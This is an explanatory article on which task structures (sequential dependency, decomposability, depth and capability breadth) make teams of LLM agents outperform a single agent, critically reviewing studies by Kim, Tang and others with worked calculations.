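# Which tasks favour several AI agents over one: sequential dependency, decomposability, depth and width

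## What is being compared, and how a task's structure is described

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop: it reads the task, reasons, takes an action such as searching the web or running code, reads the result, and repeats until it stops. Its context is the text the model receives at each turn, which contains everything the agent has read and written so far. In a multi-agent system, two or more agents work on one task, each with its own context, so they can share what they find only by sending messages. Developers build both kinds of system for research, programming and office work. Multi-agent systems do better than a single agent on some tasks and worse on others. Much of the research into why examines the structure of the task: how much its steps depend on one another, how easily it splits into parts,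 how long the chain of reasoning is, and how many kinds of skill it needs.

Single-agent and multi-agent systems differ in the number of reasoning loops they run, not in the number of tools or the amount of thinking. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, define a single-agent system as one with a single locus of reasoning. An agent that criticises and revises its own draft still counts as one agent, because the same loop does both jobs with the same history. The single agent's main advantage is that every step can draw on everything before it. Agents in a team have to condense what they know into messages, which loses detail, but they can pursue several lines of work at once, and no single context has to hold everything.

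### Five arrangements

Most comparisons use some or all of five arrangements. The first is a single agent. In the second, independent agents work without contact and a final step merges their outputs. In the version that Kim and colleagues tested, this step only joins the outputs, without voting on them or checking them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results, often over several rounds. In a decentralised team, the agents work as peers without an orchestrator, all exchanging messages and debating until they agree. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the workers message each other.

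The table gives the number of model calls each arrangement needs, up to constant factors. In it, *k* is the most iterations one agent may take, *n* is the number of agents, *r* is the number of orchestrator rounds, *d* is the number of debate rounds, and *p* is the number of rounds of messages between peers. The last column gives the coordination overhead that Kim and colleagues measured, relative to the single agent.

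| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls | Measured overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | nobody | *k* | 0% |
| Independent | each agent to the merging step | *nk* + 1 | 58% |
| Centralised | orchestrator and workers | *rnk* + *r* | 285% |
| Decentralised | every agent with every other | *dnk* + 1 | 263% |
| Hybrid | orchestrator and workers, plus some peers | *rnk* + *r* + *p* | 515% |

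The names for these structures vary. In an earlier survey, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) described equi-level, hierarchical and nested structures, which correspond roughly to the last three rows. They also described a dynamic structure, in which the roles and number of agents change during the run.

### Drawing a task as a graph

A task's dependency graph shows each step as a node, with an arrow wherever one step needs another's result. For example, comparing the profit margins of four companies takes 13 steps. For each company, an agent must find the annual report, then extract revenue and profit, then calculate the margin, and each of these steps needs the one before it. A last step ranks the four margins. The graph for this task has four separate chains of three nodes that meet in one final node.

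Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain of dependent steps. Here it is 4, because each company takes three steps and the ranking adds one more. Parallel width is the largest number of steps that can run at the same time, which here is also 4, one for each company. A ledger with 13 entries and a running balance also takes 13 steps, but each balance depends on the previous one, so the graph is a single line with depth 13 and width 1. The ledger task therefore has far more sequential dependency than the company task.

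*AdaptOrch* (2026), a paper on choosing an arrangement to suit the task, defines these ideas formally. Width is the size of the largest antichain, a set of nodes in which no node leads to any other. Depth in this paper is the highest total estimated cost of the steps along any path, which equals the number of steps on the longest path if every step has a cost of 1. Each arrow also has a coupling strength between 0 and 1, which represents how much context the two steps have to share.

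Coupling matters because a task can look wide and still split badly. A report with four chapters appears to have a width of 4, but if the chapters must use terms consistently and avoid repeating each other, four writers working separately will produce a draft that needs heavy revision. Decomposability is how far a task splits into parts that agents can do separately and then combine with little loss.

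Capability breadth, a separate property, is the range of skills, tools or fields of knowledge that a task requires. The four-company comparison is wide but not broad, since every branch uses the same skills. A patent application that passes from a chemist to a lawyer to a translator is broad but has a width of 1. Some papers call breadth "width". *Towards a Science of Collective AI* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), for example, includes the benchmark Depth-Width Writing in its catalogue of design factors. In that benchmark, depth is the number of sequential reasoning steps and width is the diversity of capabilities.

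Most of this vocabulary predates language models. In *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), Malone and Crowston defined coordination as managing dependencies between activities. They distinguished cases where one activity must finish before another starts, where two activities compete for a resource, and where several activities serve one goal. They drew on project managers' critical-path charts, parallel computing, and early distributed AI, including a 1981 scheme by Smith and Davis in which computers on a network bid for tasks. In psychology, Steiner (1972) divided group tasks into divisible and unitary ones, a distinction close to decomposability. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) tested such ideas with 1,231 people working alone or in groups on 20 tasks. Depending on the task, groups did between three times worse and 60% better than the best of an equal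 number of people working separately. A task's divisibility helped predict how groups compared, but less than whether the task had a demonstrably correct answer.

### How much faster a team can be

The graph limits how much faster a team can finish than one agent. Let *W* be the total work and *L* the length of the longest chain, both in steps of equal duration. The steps on that chain have to happen one after another, so no team can finish in less than *L*. A team of *n* equally fast agents also needs at least *W*/*n*. The speed-up over one agent is therefore at most the smaller of *W*/*L* and *n*.

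For the four companies, the limit is 13/4 = 3.25. Four agents reach it by each working on one company for three steps, after which one of them does the ranking. Two agents need seven steps, a speed-up of 13/7, or about 1.9, and a fifth agent would have nothing to do. For the ledger, the limit is 13/13 = 1, so adding agents doesn't make it faster. Uneven steps lower the limit. If one annual report takes four times as long to find as the others, the total work grows to 16, the longest chain grows to 7, and the limit falls to 16/7, or about 2.3.

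A better-known version of the limit is Amdahl's law, from parallel computing. If a fraction *p* of the work can run in parallel on *s* processors and the rest cannot, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

As processors are added, the speed-up can approach 20 if 95% of the work is parallel, but it can never exceed 2 if only 50% is. In the company comparison, 12 of the 13 steps lie on parallel branches, and the formula and the graph both give a speed-up of 3.25 for four agents. With unlimited agents, the formula gives 13 because it assumes that the parallel work can be divided without limit. The graph shows that it cannot, so the graph is the better guide for large teams.

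*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested how close real teams get to the ceiling by giving teams of one to five agents sets of 20 programming subtasks. In the highly parallel version 18 of the subtasks were independent, in a second version ten formed a chain, and in the highly serial version 16 depended on one another. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the speed-ups came out in the order that Amdahl's law predicts, but mostly below its ceiling. On the highly parallel version the speed-up was about 2.2, while the law allows 1.8 for two agents and 3.6 for five. On the highly serial version teams used 5.8 times the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and that providers bill for) for a speed-up of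 1.13. When the agents had to divide the subtasks among themselves, the median team was slower than one agent.

Part of the shortfall comes from work that the graph leaves out. *SquidAgent* (2026) identifies re-exploration as one example. A single agent learns a project's conventions once and reuses them, while each parallel worker has to rediscover them before it can do anything useful.

A graph also describes only one way of doing a task, and there may be others. Someone who wants only the ledger's final total can add the entries in pairs, then add the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, finishing in four rounds instead of 13. This shortcut fails if the bank charges a fee whenever the balance drops below zero. *Causify DataFlow* (2025), a paper on software for processing streams of data, concludes that a system that is too slow can be sped up only by shortening its longest chain, either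 by making the steps on that chain faster or by rearranging the dependencies.

So far we have compared only time, not whether a team's answer is more likely to be right. Suppose that each step in our two examples is right 98% of the time, that errors are independent and that one wrong step spoils the result. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.98 to the power of 13, about 77%, for both the companies and the ledger, because the shape of the graph does not affect the calculation. A team can improve these odds by giving a step to an agent with a fresher context or better skills, or by having a second agent check it. It can also make them worse, for instance when one agent hands over a summary that omits a figure the next one needs.

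### Dividing work and repeating it

Extra agents can either divide the work, so that each does a part, or repeat it, so that several attempt the same thing and someone picks or votes among the answers. Repetition, or redundancy, is possible even when the task can't be split. For example, five agents could each keep the whole 13-entry ledger and compare final balances. They would finish no sooner than one agent, but they might catch a mistake.

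Xu, Tian and Jiang (2026), in *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, separately varied the number of attempts at a question and how finely each attempt was divided into parallel parts. They used GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants that require web browsing, files and code. Their system was already multi-agent, so the results compare ways of using a team, not a team with a single agent. On questions of medium difficulty, one attempt with the steps in strict sequence got 29% right in 164 seconds with 51,000 tokens. Dividing that attempt as finely as possible cut the time to 144 seconds, but used 66,000 tokens and got 28% right. Five undivided attempts raised accuracy to 33%, taking 207 seconds and 88,000 tokens. Five attempts with moderate division did best, at 37%, but with the finest division accuracy fell to 25%.

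Repeated attempts also help only if the system then chooses a correct one. In the best of those settings, at least one of the five attempts was right on 47% of the questions, but the system scored ten points lower because the model acting as judge sometimes picked a wrong attempt. A single agent can also make several attempts by starting afresh each time, so a team that wins through redundancy may owe its win entirely to the number of attempts rather than to teamwork.

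### Reading the scores

Studies often report a team's gain as a percentage of the single agent's score. On its own, this figure is misleading, because the same gain in points is a larger percentage when the starting score is lower. The largest gain that Kim and colleagues report, 80.8% on financial analysis, is a rise from 0.349 to 0.631 in the share of tasks solved, or 28 percentage points. Their steepest loss, 70% on a planning game, is a fall from 0.568 to 0.170, which is a larger change (40 points) despite the smaller percentage. A 9.2% gain on web browsing is a rise from 0.318 to 0.347, or less than three points.

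A fair comparison must also account for how much computation each side uses. By the formulas in the table, three independent agents with ten iterations each make about 31 model calls, while a single agent with ten iterations makes ten. If the three agents do better, it is unclear whether the arrangement or the extra computation helped. Fan and colleagues therefore propose dividing the team's score by the best score a single agent can reach with the same total budget, and counting only a ratio above 1 as a gain from collaboration. They also want the single agent to run on the team's strongest model and to use its budget in a way that suits the task, such as making repeated attempts at a set of mathematics problems or thinking longer about one complex plan.

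The outcome of a comparison can depend on whether the budget is measured in tokens, iterations, tool calls or money, because two sides that match on one can differ widely on another. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations by giving each team member fewer and the single agent proportionally more. This is a fairer test than most, but equal iterations need not mean equal tokens, because agents that read one another's messages take in more text per iteration. An agent allowed thirty turns can also stop after eight.

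## The case that parallel tasks gain and sequential tasks lose

One view is that the choice between one agent and several depends on whether parts of the work can be done in parallel. In a January 2026 summary for Google Research, Kim and colleagues wrote that coordination greatly improves results on tasks with parallel parts and worsens them on tasks whose steps depend on one another. The main evidence is their experiment, run by researchers at Google and MIT.

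The argument starts from how much agents have to tell each other. In a sequential task, each step changes the situation that the next step starts from, so agents have to pass on much of the history in messages. Agents working on a parallel task need to share much less. For example, an agent that reads one company's filings can send back a few figures instead of the hundreds of pages they came from.

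Kim and colleagues argue that limited token budgets also favour parallel tasks. An agent that has to check constraints and keep track of a changing situation uses most of its tokens before it communicates with anyone, and every message then leaves fewer tokens for thinking. If the task splits cleanly, each agent finishes its part with tokens left over, which the team can use to combine partial answers.

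### The experiment

The study tested 260 configurations, each consisting of one model in one arrangement on one benchmark. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in all five arrangements on four benchmarks, for 180 configurations, and eight models in all five arrangements on two more benchmarks, for the other 80. The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

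On each benchmark, every arrangement had the same task prompts and tools, so that differences in score would come from the arrangement. The researchers did not tune the prompts to particular models, and they note that tuning them to each arrangement might change the results.

It is harder to tell how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues report that all the arrangements had the same budget of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt. The overheads of 58% to 515% given earlier count turns, the exchanges in which an agent reasons and gets a response, so they don't contradict this. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the hybrid team averaged 44.3, which is 515% more.

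Both figures can be right if a team's turns are shorter. If 4,800 tokens are spread evenly across turns, the single agent has about 670 per turn, independent agents 420, a decentralised team 180, a centralised team 170 and a hybrid team 110. On this reading, teams divide the same number of tokens among more turns, which is why the researchers expect them to run short of tokens for reasoning on tasks with a lot to keep track of.

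However, other figures in the preprint are inconsistent with equal budgets. The centralised team had almost the same success rate as the single agent, but its success per thousand tokens was 3.1 times lower, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. The figures would be compatible if the 4,800 excludes messages between agents and covers only reasoning.

The limits on iterations also look uneven. Kim and colleagues list a limit of ten iterations for a single agent. A decentralised team gets 27 (three agents, three rounds, three iterations each), and the workers in a centralised team get up to 45 (three agents, five rounds, three iterations each). If the teams did have more iterations, their losses on sequential tasks are stronger evidence against using teams there, and their gains on parallel tasks are weaker evidence in favour.

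### Gains and losses

The table gives the share of tasks solved, averaged over the models, with each team's change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Weakest team | Strongest team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 50 questions for a junior financial analyst | 0.349 | Independent, 0.548 (+57%) | Centralised, 0.631 (+80.8%) |
| PlanCraft | 100 crafting problems in the game Minecraft | 0.568 | Independent, 0.170 (−70%) | Hybrid, 0.346 (−39%) |
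| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 questions that need several websites | 0.318 | Independent, 0.207 (−35%) | Decentralised, 0.347 (+9.2%) |
| Workbench | 100 office jobs, such as email and scheduling | 0.629 | Independent, 0.560 (−11%) | Decentralised, 0.664 (+5.6%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 reported problems in real software | 0.522 | Independent, 0.444 (−15%) | Hybrid, 0.511 (−2%) |
| Terminal-Bench | 20 jobs on a computer's command line | 0.344 | Centralised, 0.278 (−19%) | Independent, 0.350 (+2%) |

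The two clear results are on Finance-Agent and PlanCraft. Every kind of team gained at least 20 percentage points on Finance-Agent, where the decentralised and hybrid teams improved by 74.5% and 73.1%, close to the centralised team's gain. On PlanCraft every kind of team lost at least 22 points, with the centralised team down 50.3% and the decentralised team down 41.5%. Models from all three companies gained on Finance-Agent and lost on PlanCraft. Kim and colleagues report PlanCraft losses ranging from 25% for Google's models to 54.5% for Anthropic's.

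Averages over tasks hide this contrast. On the first four benchmarks together, the single agent solved 46.6% of the tasks, and the three kinds of team whose agents communicate solved between 45.2% and 47.7%. These averages are close, but the choice between one agent and a team can matter a great deal for a particular task, which is the strongest reason to look at task structure.

The other four benchmarks are much less decisive. The best team gained about three points on BrowseComp-Plus and three and a half on Workbench. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench had only 20 tasks each, because running them is expensive, and the uncertainty for a single model is typically about 20 points either way. GPT-5, for example, solved 65% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and 70% in a decentralised team, with intervals of 45% to 85% and 50% to 90%. Averaging over models steadies the numbers, but all the models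 attempted the same 20 tasks. (These averages cover nine models, because the published scores include Gemini 3 Flash, which the count of 260 leaves out.)

### What the agents did

To explain the contrast, Kim and colleagues examined execution traces, the records of what each agent did. One PlanCraft task was to make a diorite wall, which takes six blocks of diorite in a two-by-three pattern. The single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns.

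For this job, the centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check the inventory and a third do the crafting. Looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent can see the inventory, so the first two roles only added messages. The job's dependency graph is a line of three steps, with a width of 1, so dividing the job could not make it faster.

The Finance-Agent trace concerns a merger. The single agent searched the web for news and got superficial results. It then searched EDGAR, the US financial regulator's database of company filings, but not in depth, and spent its third to seventh turns following leads one after another. In the centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, another the filings, and a third the effect on the company's operations. None of them needed another's results before the orchestrator combined their findings.

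These traces show how the proposed mechanism could work, but each fits other explanations too. The wall job is very short as well as sequential, and an orchestrator would hardly be worth its overhead for three quick steps even if they could run in parallel. The orchestrator also divided the job badly when it could have given all of it to one worker. Some of the loss on PlanCraft may therefore come from a forced division that a better-instructed orchestrator would have avoided.

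In the merger example, the single agent stopped after seven turns, while centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns across the study. The team may have done better because it searched for longer. A single agent told to cover news, filings and operations in turn might have closed part of the gap, but the trace doesn't show how much.

### Catching and spreading errors

Kim and colleagues also argue that some arrangements catch mistakes while others let them through. In the Google Research summary, they describe error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake carries through to the final result. Their error amplification factor is 1 for a single agent, 4.4 for a centralised team, 5.1 for a hybrid, 7.8 for a decentralised team and 17.2 for independent agents. A reader could easily conclude that independent agents give wrong answers 17 times as often as a single agent.

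That is impossible. The single agent failed on 53.4% of the tasks in the first four benchmarks, so even a team that failed on every task would have failed only 1.87 times as often.

The confusion comes from two measures with similar names. Task-level amplification is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Independent agents failed on 63.0% of those tasks and the single agent on 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. The ratio for the centralised team is 1.01. Kim and colleagues put the task-level figures at about 1.1 to 1.3.

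The factors of 4.4 to 17.2 are trace-level amplification, which uses the tokens in the execution traces to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. This figure can be large while the task-level figure stays close to 1, because a team can do a lot of extra work and still get the answer right, or do it on a task that the single agent would have failed anyway. The trace-level figure is also hard to interpret for independent agents, because they do not coordinate and the researchers count no coordination failures for them.

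The trace-level factors cannshow which tasks suit a team, because the researchers used a single value for each arrangement across all the benchmarks. Independent agents, for example, have a factor of 17.2 both on Finance-Agent, where they gained 57%, and on PlanCraft, where they lost 70%.

Having agents check one another's work reduced factual errors by 22.7% on average and by 31.4% on Finance-Agent, while using independent agents slightly increased them. Centralised teams also kept track of context better, failing to use something already established in 8.3% of cases, against a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. This counts against the idea that passing messages always loses information, since an orchestrator that combines the findings can also recover what a single agent would have overlooked. More elaborate communication led to more coordination failures, which occurred in 12.4% of cases for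 hybrid teams and 1.8% for centralised ones.

Kim and colleagues attribute the large reduction on Finance-Agent to its structured numerical answers, which are easy to check. Ease of checking is different from ease of division, and for the human groups in *The Task Space*, a property similar to ease of checking was the better predictor of the two. But checking cannot account for most of the gain on Finance-Agent, because independent agents, which do not check each other, achieved 20 of the centralised team's 28 extra points.

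### The domain complexity score

A general claim about sequential tasks needs some measure of how sequential each task is. Kim and colleagues gave each benchmark a domain complexity score from 0 to 1. In an appendix, they explain that they based it on three properties:

- sequential interdependence, or how far the steps have to follow a strict order
- state-space complexity, or how much the situation changes while the agent works
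- coordination overhead sensitivity, or how far teams had fallen below the single agent in practice

They then calibrated the score against the observed performance of the teams.

The score is therefore based partly on the results it is meant to explain. In the regression, teams do worse as complexity rises, but a score built this way would tend to produce that pattern even if the order of the steps made no difference.

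Despite this advantage, the score does not clearly separate the benchmarks where teams gain from those where they lose. Kim and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.40, with gains below it and losses above it.

| Benchmark | Complexity score | Range of team results |
|---|---|---|
| Workbench | 0.000 | −11% to +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.255 | −15% to −2% |
| Finance-Agent | 0.407 | +57% to +80.8% |
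| Terminal-Bench | 0.414 | −19% to +2% |
| PlanCraft | 0.419 | −70% to −39% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.839 | −35% to +9.2% |

Finance-Agent is just above the threshold and has by far the largest gains. SWE-bench Verified is well below it, and every kind of team did worse on that benchmark than a single agent. Finance-Agent and PlanCraft have the most opposed results in the study but are only 0.012 apart.

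In the main text of the preprint, Kim and colleagues describe the score differently, as the typical number of interactions the best single agent needed to finish a task, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This count would not be circular, but it would measure a task's length rather than its sequential dependency. The ledger and the four-company comparison from the previous section would get the same score, despite their opposite structures.

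### Whether decomposability explains the contrast

Kim and colleagues base their main conclusion on two benchmarks, Finance-Agent and PlanCraft, which have nearly the same complexity but had opposite results. They attribute the difference to decomposability, because financial questions split into parallel parts and crafting problems do not.

This hypothesis is sensible and fits both traces. But the two equal scores don't isolate decomposability, because the benchmarks differ in other ways that matter. The single agent solved far more of PlanCraft than of Finance-Agent, which left teams less room to improve on PlanCraft. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, treats the single agent's score as the most robust predictor of whether a team helps.

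The benchmarks also measure success differently. In Finance-Agent, graders compare answers with an expert's list of points, so a team that combines three reports may score well simply by covering more of those points. In PlanCraft, agents have to produce an item in a game, so extra text doesn't raise the score, and agents that move the same materials can get in each other's way.

The researchers also had no separate measure of decomposability and identified it from the traces after they knew which benchmarks had gained and which had lost. A stricter test would have been to have people rate how well each task divides before any team attempted it, then compare the ratings with the results.

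Kim and colleagues' descriptions of the other benchmarks are a rough substitute for that test, and they give the hypothesis little support. They describe Workbench as having clear boundaries between subtasks and few sequential constraints, yet its best team gained only 3.5 points. They call the tasks in SWE-bench Verified decomposable, yet no kind of team gained there on average. They offer other explanations for these results, including Workbench's 16 tools and the high scores that single agents already had on SWE-bench. Those explanations may be right, but they imply that a task can divide well and still gain little or nothing from a team. The evidence that teams do worse on sequential tasks comes almost entirely from PlanCraft.

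It is also unclear what each of the independent agents was doing. Kim and colleagues say in the preprint that the arrangement with independent agents isolates the effect of an ensemble, which normally means several attempts at the same task. But in the Google Research summary, they say that the agents work in parallel on subtasks.

If each agent attempted the whole task, most of the gain on Finance-Agent came from redundancy, since independent agents achieved 20 of the 28 points. The collapse on PlanCraft would then need a different explanation, because an agent that does every step itself has the full history and loses no information in messages. It might have had too few iterations, or the agents might have interfered with one another. If the agents instead worked on separate parts, both results fit the hypothesis much better. Financial findings can be combined at the end, but an agent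 crafting an item cannot use a recipe that only another agent has looked up.

The study also covers a narrower range of structures than the words "parallel" and "sequential" suggest. Kim and colleagues chose only benchmarks in which later actions depend on earlier observations, so even Finance-Agent contains chains of dependent steps, and none of the six is purely parallel. They varied the model and the arrangement of agents, but task structure changed only between benchmarks, along with subject, grading and difficulty. A direct test would use one set of tasks and change only how much the parts depend on each other, as Mieczkowski and colleagues did with their programming subtasks when they measured speed.

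## The case that deeper and wider tasks gain more from several agents

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that a team's advantage over a single agent grows as the chain of steps gets longer and, to a lesser extent, as each step needs more kinds of skill. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results, in which teams did worst on PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. Both findings could be right because the teams work differently. In the PlanCraft trace, the orchestrator divided the steps among the agents, but in Tang and colleagues' model every agent attempts every step.

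Depth has its usual sense in their paper, but width means capability breadth, counted as the number of capabilities that each step needs.

### The formula

Suppose a task has *d* steps and each step needs *w* capabilities. An agent uses each capability correctly with probability *q*. Tang and colleagues treat these successes as independent, on the grounds that using an astronomy term correctly makes it no easier or harder to use a cookery term. An agent therefore gets one step right with probability *s* = *q*^*w*. A single agent has to get every step right, so it succeeds with probability

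*s*^*d* = *q*^(*wd*).

In the team, *N* agents attempt each step. At least one of them is right with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*. A selector then looks at the answers and, if there is a correct one, picks it with probability *r*. The team succeeds with probability

[*r*(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)]^*d*.

The paper's printed definition puts *r* outside the power, which would mean the selector acts only once in the whole task. The proofs in its appendix put *r* inside the power, and the limit that Tang and colleagues state for width follows only from that version. In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, a theoretical paper on when teams help, Anchan and Sen (2026) also take that version to be the intended one.

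Tang and colleagues measure the gain as a proportion of the single agent's success rate. Dividing one formula by the other gives a gain of *f*^*d* − 1, where

*f* = *r*(1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*) / *s*

is the team's advantage on one step. If *f* is above 1, every extra step multiplies the team's relative advantage by *f* again, so the gain rises with depth and has no upper limit.

For width, it helps to rewrite the same quantity as a sum:

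*f* = *r*[1 + (1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² + … + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1)].

Adding capabilities makes *s* smaller, which makes every term after the first larger, so the gain also rises with width. This growth is limited because there are only *N* terms and none can exceed 1. As width increases, *f* approaches *rN* and the gain approaches (*rN*)^*d* − 1. When an agent almost never gets a step right, three attempts are about three times as likely as one to include a success, and never more than three times as likely.

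All of this assumes that *f* is above 1. Tang and colleagues define the gain only for cases where the team outperforms the single agent, which leaves out some ordinary cases. Suppose an agent gets 98% of steps right (*q* = 0.99, *w* = 2) and three such agents share a selector with *r* = 0.95. The team completes a five-step task 77% of the time, against 90% for the single agent, and a ten-step task 60% of the time, against 82%. If the selector is less reliable than the agents it chooses between, longer tasks increase the team's disadvantage.

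### Depth against width

Tang and colleagues conclude from the two limits that depth matters more than width. But the limits describe what happens as depth or width becomes very large, and can't be used to tell which matters more over ordinary ranges. The table assumes *q* = 0.9 and three agents, and starts from a task with five steps and two capabilities per step.

| Steps | Capabilities per step | Single agent | Team, *r* = 0.95 | Gain | Team, *r* = 1 | Gain |
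|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 114% | 0.97 | 177% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.56 | 360% | 0.93 | 668% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.63 | 417% | 0.81 | 568% |

Doubling the width raises the gain more than doubling the depth when the selector is right 95% of the time, but doubling the depth raises it more when the selector is perfect.

The single agent does equally badly on the two harder tasks, since both need 20 correct uses of a capability. The team's results differ between them because the selector acts ten times on the deeper task and five times on the wider one. More selections let the team combine one agent's correct first half with another agent's correct second half, but they also give the selector more chances to choose wrongly. In this example the two effects balance when *r* is about 0.973. Whether depth matters more than width therefore depends partly on how good the selector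 is.

The percentage gain can rise while the difference in success rates shrinks. With *r* = 0.95, the team leads by 40 percentage points at five steps and by 44 at ten. At 20 steps the gain is about 2,000%, but the lead has fallen to 30 points, with the team succeeding 31% of the time and the single agent 1.5%. The limit on the gain as width grows matters even less in practice. For five steps that limit is about 18,700%, and a task with 20 capabilities per step is still well short of it, even though the single agent then succeeds 0.003% of the time and the team 0.27%.

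### The experiments

Tang and colleagues tested the prediction on arithmetic and on writing. Every agent ran on Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from 2024. The single agent reasoned step by step and gave one answer. The agents in a team debated by first answering separately, then reading one another's reasoning and revising their own. Another agent then wrote the final answer. Teams had four to six members, including that last agent.

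The 900 arithmetic problems came from *DyVal* (2023), a generator that builds each problem from a tree of operations. Tang and colleagues varied the tree's depth (the number of levels) and width (the number of branches at each node) from 2 to 4 each, with 100 problems for each combination.

For the 2,500 writing tasks, an agent had to write a coherent essay of 4, 8, 12, 16 or 20 sentences, using as many keywords as sentences. Depth was the number of sentences, and width was the diversity of the keywords, measured as the entropy of the occupational groups they came from. This entropy is close to 0 if nearly all the keywords belong to one group and 1 if each belongs to a different group. The score was a mark for meeting the constraints multiplied by a language model's rating of the essay's quality.

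Single agents and teams both did worse as tasks became deeper or wider, but the team's relative gain over the single agent grew. To compare the effects of depth and width, Tang and colleagues fitted regressions of the gain on depth, on width and on both together. Each property's Shapley share is the average of the variation it explains alone and the extra variation it explains when added to a regression on the other. Depth had the larger share for both arithmetic and writing.

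These shares depend on how far the researchers varied each property. In the writing tasks, the deepest essay was five times as long as the shallowest, while width varied only as much as the diversity of randomly drawn keyword sets. In arithmetic the two ranges match, but adding a level creates more work than adding a branch. A full tree with two levels of operations and two inputs to each has 3 operations. Doubling the levels makes 15, while doubling the inputs makes only 5. In *DyVal*'s own tests, depth also made problems harder than any other setting did, and a relative gain tends to be larger where the single agent scores lower.

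The measures also match the theory only loosely. Adding branches at a node does not require more kinds of skill, because the same five operations are available at every width. A longer essay has both more keywords to fit in and more sentences to connect. The gains were much larger on writing than on arithmetic, but the quality ratings of the team's and the single agent's writing stayed within about 5% of each other. The single agent did worse mainly because it broke constraints more often, for example by leaving out a keyword. It might have made up part of the difference by checking its draft against the keyword list.

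The formula also differs from the team that Tang and colleagues built. In the formula a selector acts after every step, but in the experiment the last agent saw complete answers. If a selector can only choose among complete answers, the team succeeds with probability *r*[1 − (1 − *s*^*d*)^*N*]. In the example with *r* = 0.95, the gain is then 97% at five steps and 152% at ten, and it can never exceed *rN* − 1, or 185%. Depth and width also have the same effect in this case, because only their product matters. A debate probably falls between the two formulas, since an agent can adopt a correct step from another agent's reasoning. The gain can grow without limit as depth increases only if selection happens during the task, and an experiment with two to four levels could not show whether growth is unlimited.

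### Repeating steps instead of dividing them

The main objection to using this result as advice on dividing work is that the agents in the model don't divide any work. Anchan and Sen point out that the workers never hand anything over, and that the single agent is as accurate on its last step as on its first. The team's only advantage is that it gets more attempts at each step. They call the result "a correct theorem about free, independent redundancy". Whether to split a long task among agents depends on how much an agent's accuracy falls as its context fills and how much is lost in a handoff, and the formula omits both.

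The team uses more compute than the single agent. On the five-step task, three agents make 15 attempts and the selector makes five choices, while the single agent makes five attempts. One agent that made three attempts at each step and used the same selector would succeed exactly as often as the team. Tang and colleagues did not match compute in their experiments, so their results can't separate the benefit of debate from the benefit of extra answers.

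### When agents fail together

The formula is also valid only if the agents' mistakes are independent. Tang and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that each agent generates its final answer separately. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which proposes voting on each small step of a task, justifies it on the grounds that each attempt uses a different random seed. Neither reason is enough, because agents that run on the same model share its misconceptions, and after a debate they have also read the same arguments.

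Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) compared 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. As a selector, the vote therefore had an *r* of about 0.857, which would reduce the gain in the five-step example from 114% to 28%.

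Shared mistakes limit how far voting can reduce the failure rate. For example, a model might fail 10% of the time on each of two sets of questions. In the first set, every question has a 10% chance of a wrong answer, so three votes cut the failure rate to 2.8%, and more votes bring it close to zero. In the second, the model always fails on a tenth of the questions and never on the rest, so the failure rate stays at 10% even with a thousand votes.

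Anchan and Sen prove the general version as their Theorem 5. As the number of samples grows, the failure rate of a majority vote approaches the share of questions on which a sample is more likely to be wrong than right, plus half the share on which the odds are even. *Odds Law* (2026) reaches the same condition, showing that shared influences only slow the vote's convergence if they never push the whole group below chance. The limit can be lower for questions with many possible answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) shows that the right answer then only has to be the most common one, so it can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers scatter.

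The correlation between two samples' errors limits the floor without fixing it. If *ε* is the average failure rate and *ρ* is the correlation, the floor is at most

*ρε*(1 − *ε*) / [*ρε*(1 − *ε*) + (½ − *ε*)²].

Anchan and Sen give the example of a 5.5% failure rate (*ε*) with a correlation (*ρ*) of 0.12, for which the floor cannot exceed 3.1%. Under a simple "common shock", where all the samples share one result with probability *ρ* and are otherwise independent, the floor is *ρε*, or about 0.7%.

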